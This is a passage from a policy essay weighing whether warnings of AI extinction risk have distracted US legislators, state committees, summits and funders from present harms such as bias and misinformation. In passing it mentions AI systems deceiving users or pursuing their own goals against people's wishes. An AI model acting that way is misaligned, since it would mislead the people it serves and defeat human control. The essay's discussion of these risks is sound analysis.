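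In Leach's account, the senators often made the companies' promises sound more certain. Altman told them that his tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At a later hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal said of a pause, the alarmists' main request, "I don't think it's going to happen."

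Leach was looking for ideas that serve the industry, so she may have been less likely to treat an idea that frightens the industry as a theme. Still, two of the six hearings dealt only with existing problems, namely AI's effect on journalism and faked videos in elections. The largest promise in her account came from Stuart Russell, an alarmist who had signed the pause letter. He told senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

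That detail suggests a better version of the claim, which is that promises of utopia distract from present harms more than warnings of extinction do. Gebru and her co-authors had warned against being distracted by a "utopia or apocalypse", but later arguments have mostly been about the apocalypse. Leach's hearings are better evidence about the utopia. A senator who expects a cure for cancer has a reason to accept biased software as a trade-off, whereas fear of extinction is a reason to want stricter control of the companies that sell it.

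State governments show a similar pattern. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks mentioned in all 18 reports that official AI committees in American states had published with those in a large collection of research papers. Discrimination came up in 61% of the state reports and misinformation in 44%. None discussed an AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, although 48% of the research papers did.

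The committees neglected some of the harms that critics care about. Only 16% of the reports mentioned the concentration of power, and the same share mentioned damage to the environment. None of the reports warned of rogue machines, so such warnings can hardly have displaced these harms. The committees were more interested in benefits than in risks in every part of the economy, and in agriculture they named no risks. They also heard a good deal from companies. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three came from civic groups.

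Several laws and orders also deal with present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the first extinction debate, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Migineishvili and colleagues note that the Trump administration later dismantled such policies because it thought they held back innovation. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. That autumn California passed one law on catastrophic risks from the largest models and another on companion chatbots, including how they must respond to users who talk of suicide. These examples don't cover every AI law, but they show that a legislature can deal with both subjects in the same session.

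Some legislators have adopted the critics' argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

The critics have a stronger case about particular meetings. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers, and only one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers said existing national and international efforts were the best place to deal with present harms. That division of labor is reasonable if those efforts have comparable money and prestige, but they don't usually attract prime ministers and company heads.

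The White House accord of September 2026 is similar, since its controls on dangerous models do nothing for a tenant rejected by faulty software. But the administration dislikes regulation, and probably would not have helped such a tenant even if no one there had heard of superintelligence.

Most of the evidence on American legislators up to 2025 contradicts the claim that fear of extinction distracted them from present harms, though the two meetings give the claim some support. The evidence suggests that promised benefits and the industry's presence are likelier causes of any neglect. Evidence is still lacking on what legislators and editors have dropped since the alarms of September 2026, which would matter most now.

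### Money

It is harder to test whether the warnings divert money, partly because many projects address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Research that stops a model from deceiving its users could prevent fraud today and a loss of control later.

The grants that are easy to compare differ greatly in size. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI came to $3.85 million a year. The Ford Foundation has been a major funder of work on present harms. Its 2021 grants to Gebru's institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, totaled about $450,000 a year.

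To show that warnings of extinction divert money from work on AI's present harms, critics would have to identify donors who would otherwise have funded that work. A gap in funding between the two causes doesn't show this, and Thiel and Tallinn don't look like such donors. Effective altruists also pay for mosquito nets, so the money they spend on AI may have come from malaria prevention rather than research on biased software.

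The little evidence on timing counts slightly against the idea that warnings of extinction divert money from work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the company heads signed their statement on extinction, Ford gave the same two groups new grants worth about $1 million a year, roughly double the earlier rate. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for efforts focused on present harms, without giving a timetable. But foundations plan grants well in advance, and they might have given even more if extinction had not been in the news.

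Competition is more likely inside governments, where one department may pay for both kinds of work. An engineer who spends the year testing whether a model can help make a weapon isn't available to test whether another model treats job applicants fairly. Measuring this competition would require tracking the budgets and staff of particular agencies over several years, and a few grants from 2023 aren't enough to show it.

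Critics also say that talk of extinction draws investment into AI and so makes present harms worse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into three claims that must all be true: investment has risen, talk of extinction caused the rise, and the extra investment has distracted people from present harms. The second claim is the weakest. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the AI boom that followed frightened people.

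There is little evidence that warnings of extinction divert money from work on present harms. The figures from 2023 don't support the claim, but they are too few to refute it.

### Whether the two concerns help each other

Some researchers think it is a mistake to set present harms against extinction risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (August 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that solving AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. One reason, given in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), is that present harms may make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. A country whose citizens no longer believe anything they read, for instance, would probably cope badly with a pandemic. Misinformation, which doesn't require a superintelligence, is therefore a concern even for someone who cares only about human survival.

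Price adds that early decisions about a technology can limit later ones. If governments never learn to hold a company accountable for an unfair hiring program, they are unlikely to do so for something far more powerful. Some people on the other side agree that both problems deserve attention. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, shared a statement on AI's harms that Gebru had signed. Nelson then cited a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future risks both "warrant urgent attention".

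One objection is that addressing both extinction and present harms can still leave some people out. The article on the United Nations compact doesn't dismiss existential risk entirely, but it asks whose lives people have in mind when they call it the most important risk. It mentions misinformation in Kenya, which was doing damage before chatbots arrived. It also says the usual list of immediate harms fits poorer countries badly, so adding that list to a warning about extinction wouldn't be enough.

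Some remedies address both concerns better than others. Gebru and her co-authors want companies to disclose how they build their systems and to be liable for the results, and both rules would also help someone who fears a loss of control. A pause on large models, like the one in the House bill of September 2026, could miss a program that sorts job applications or sets a driver's pay, because such programs can use far too little computing to be covered.
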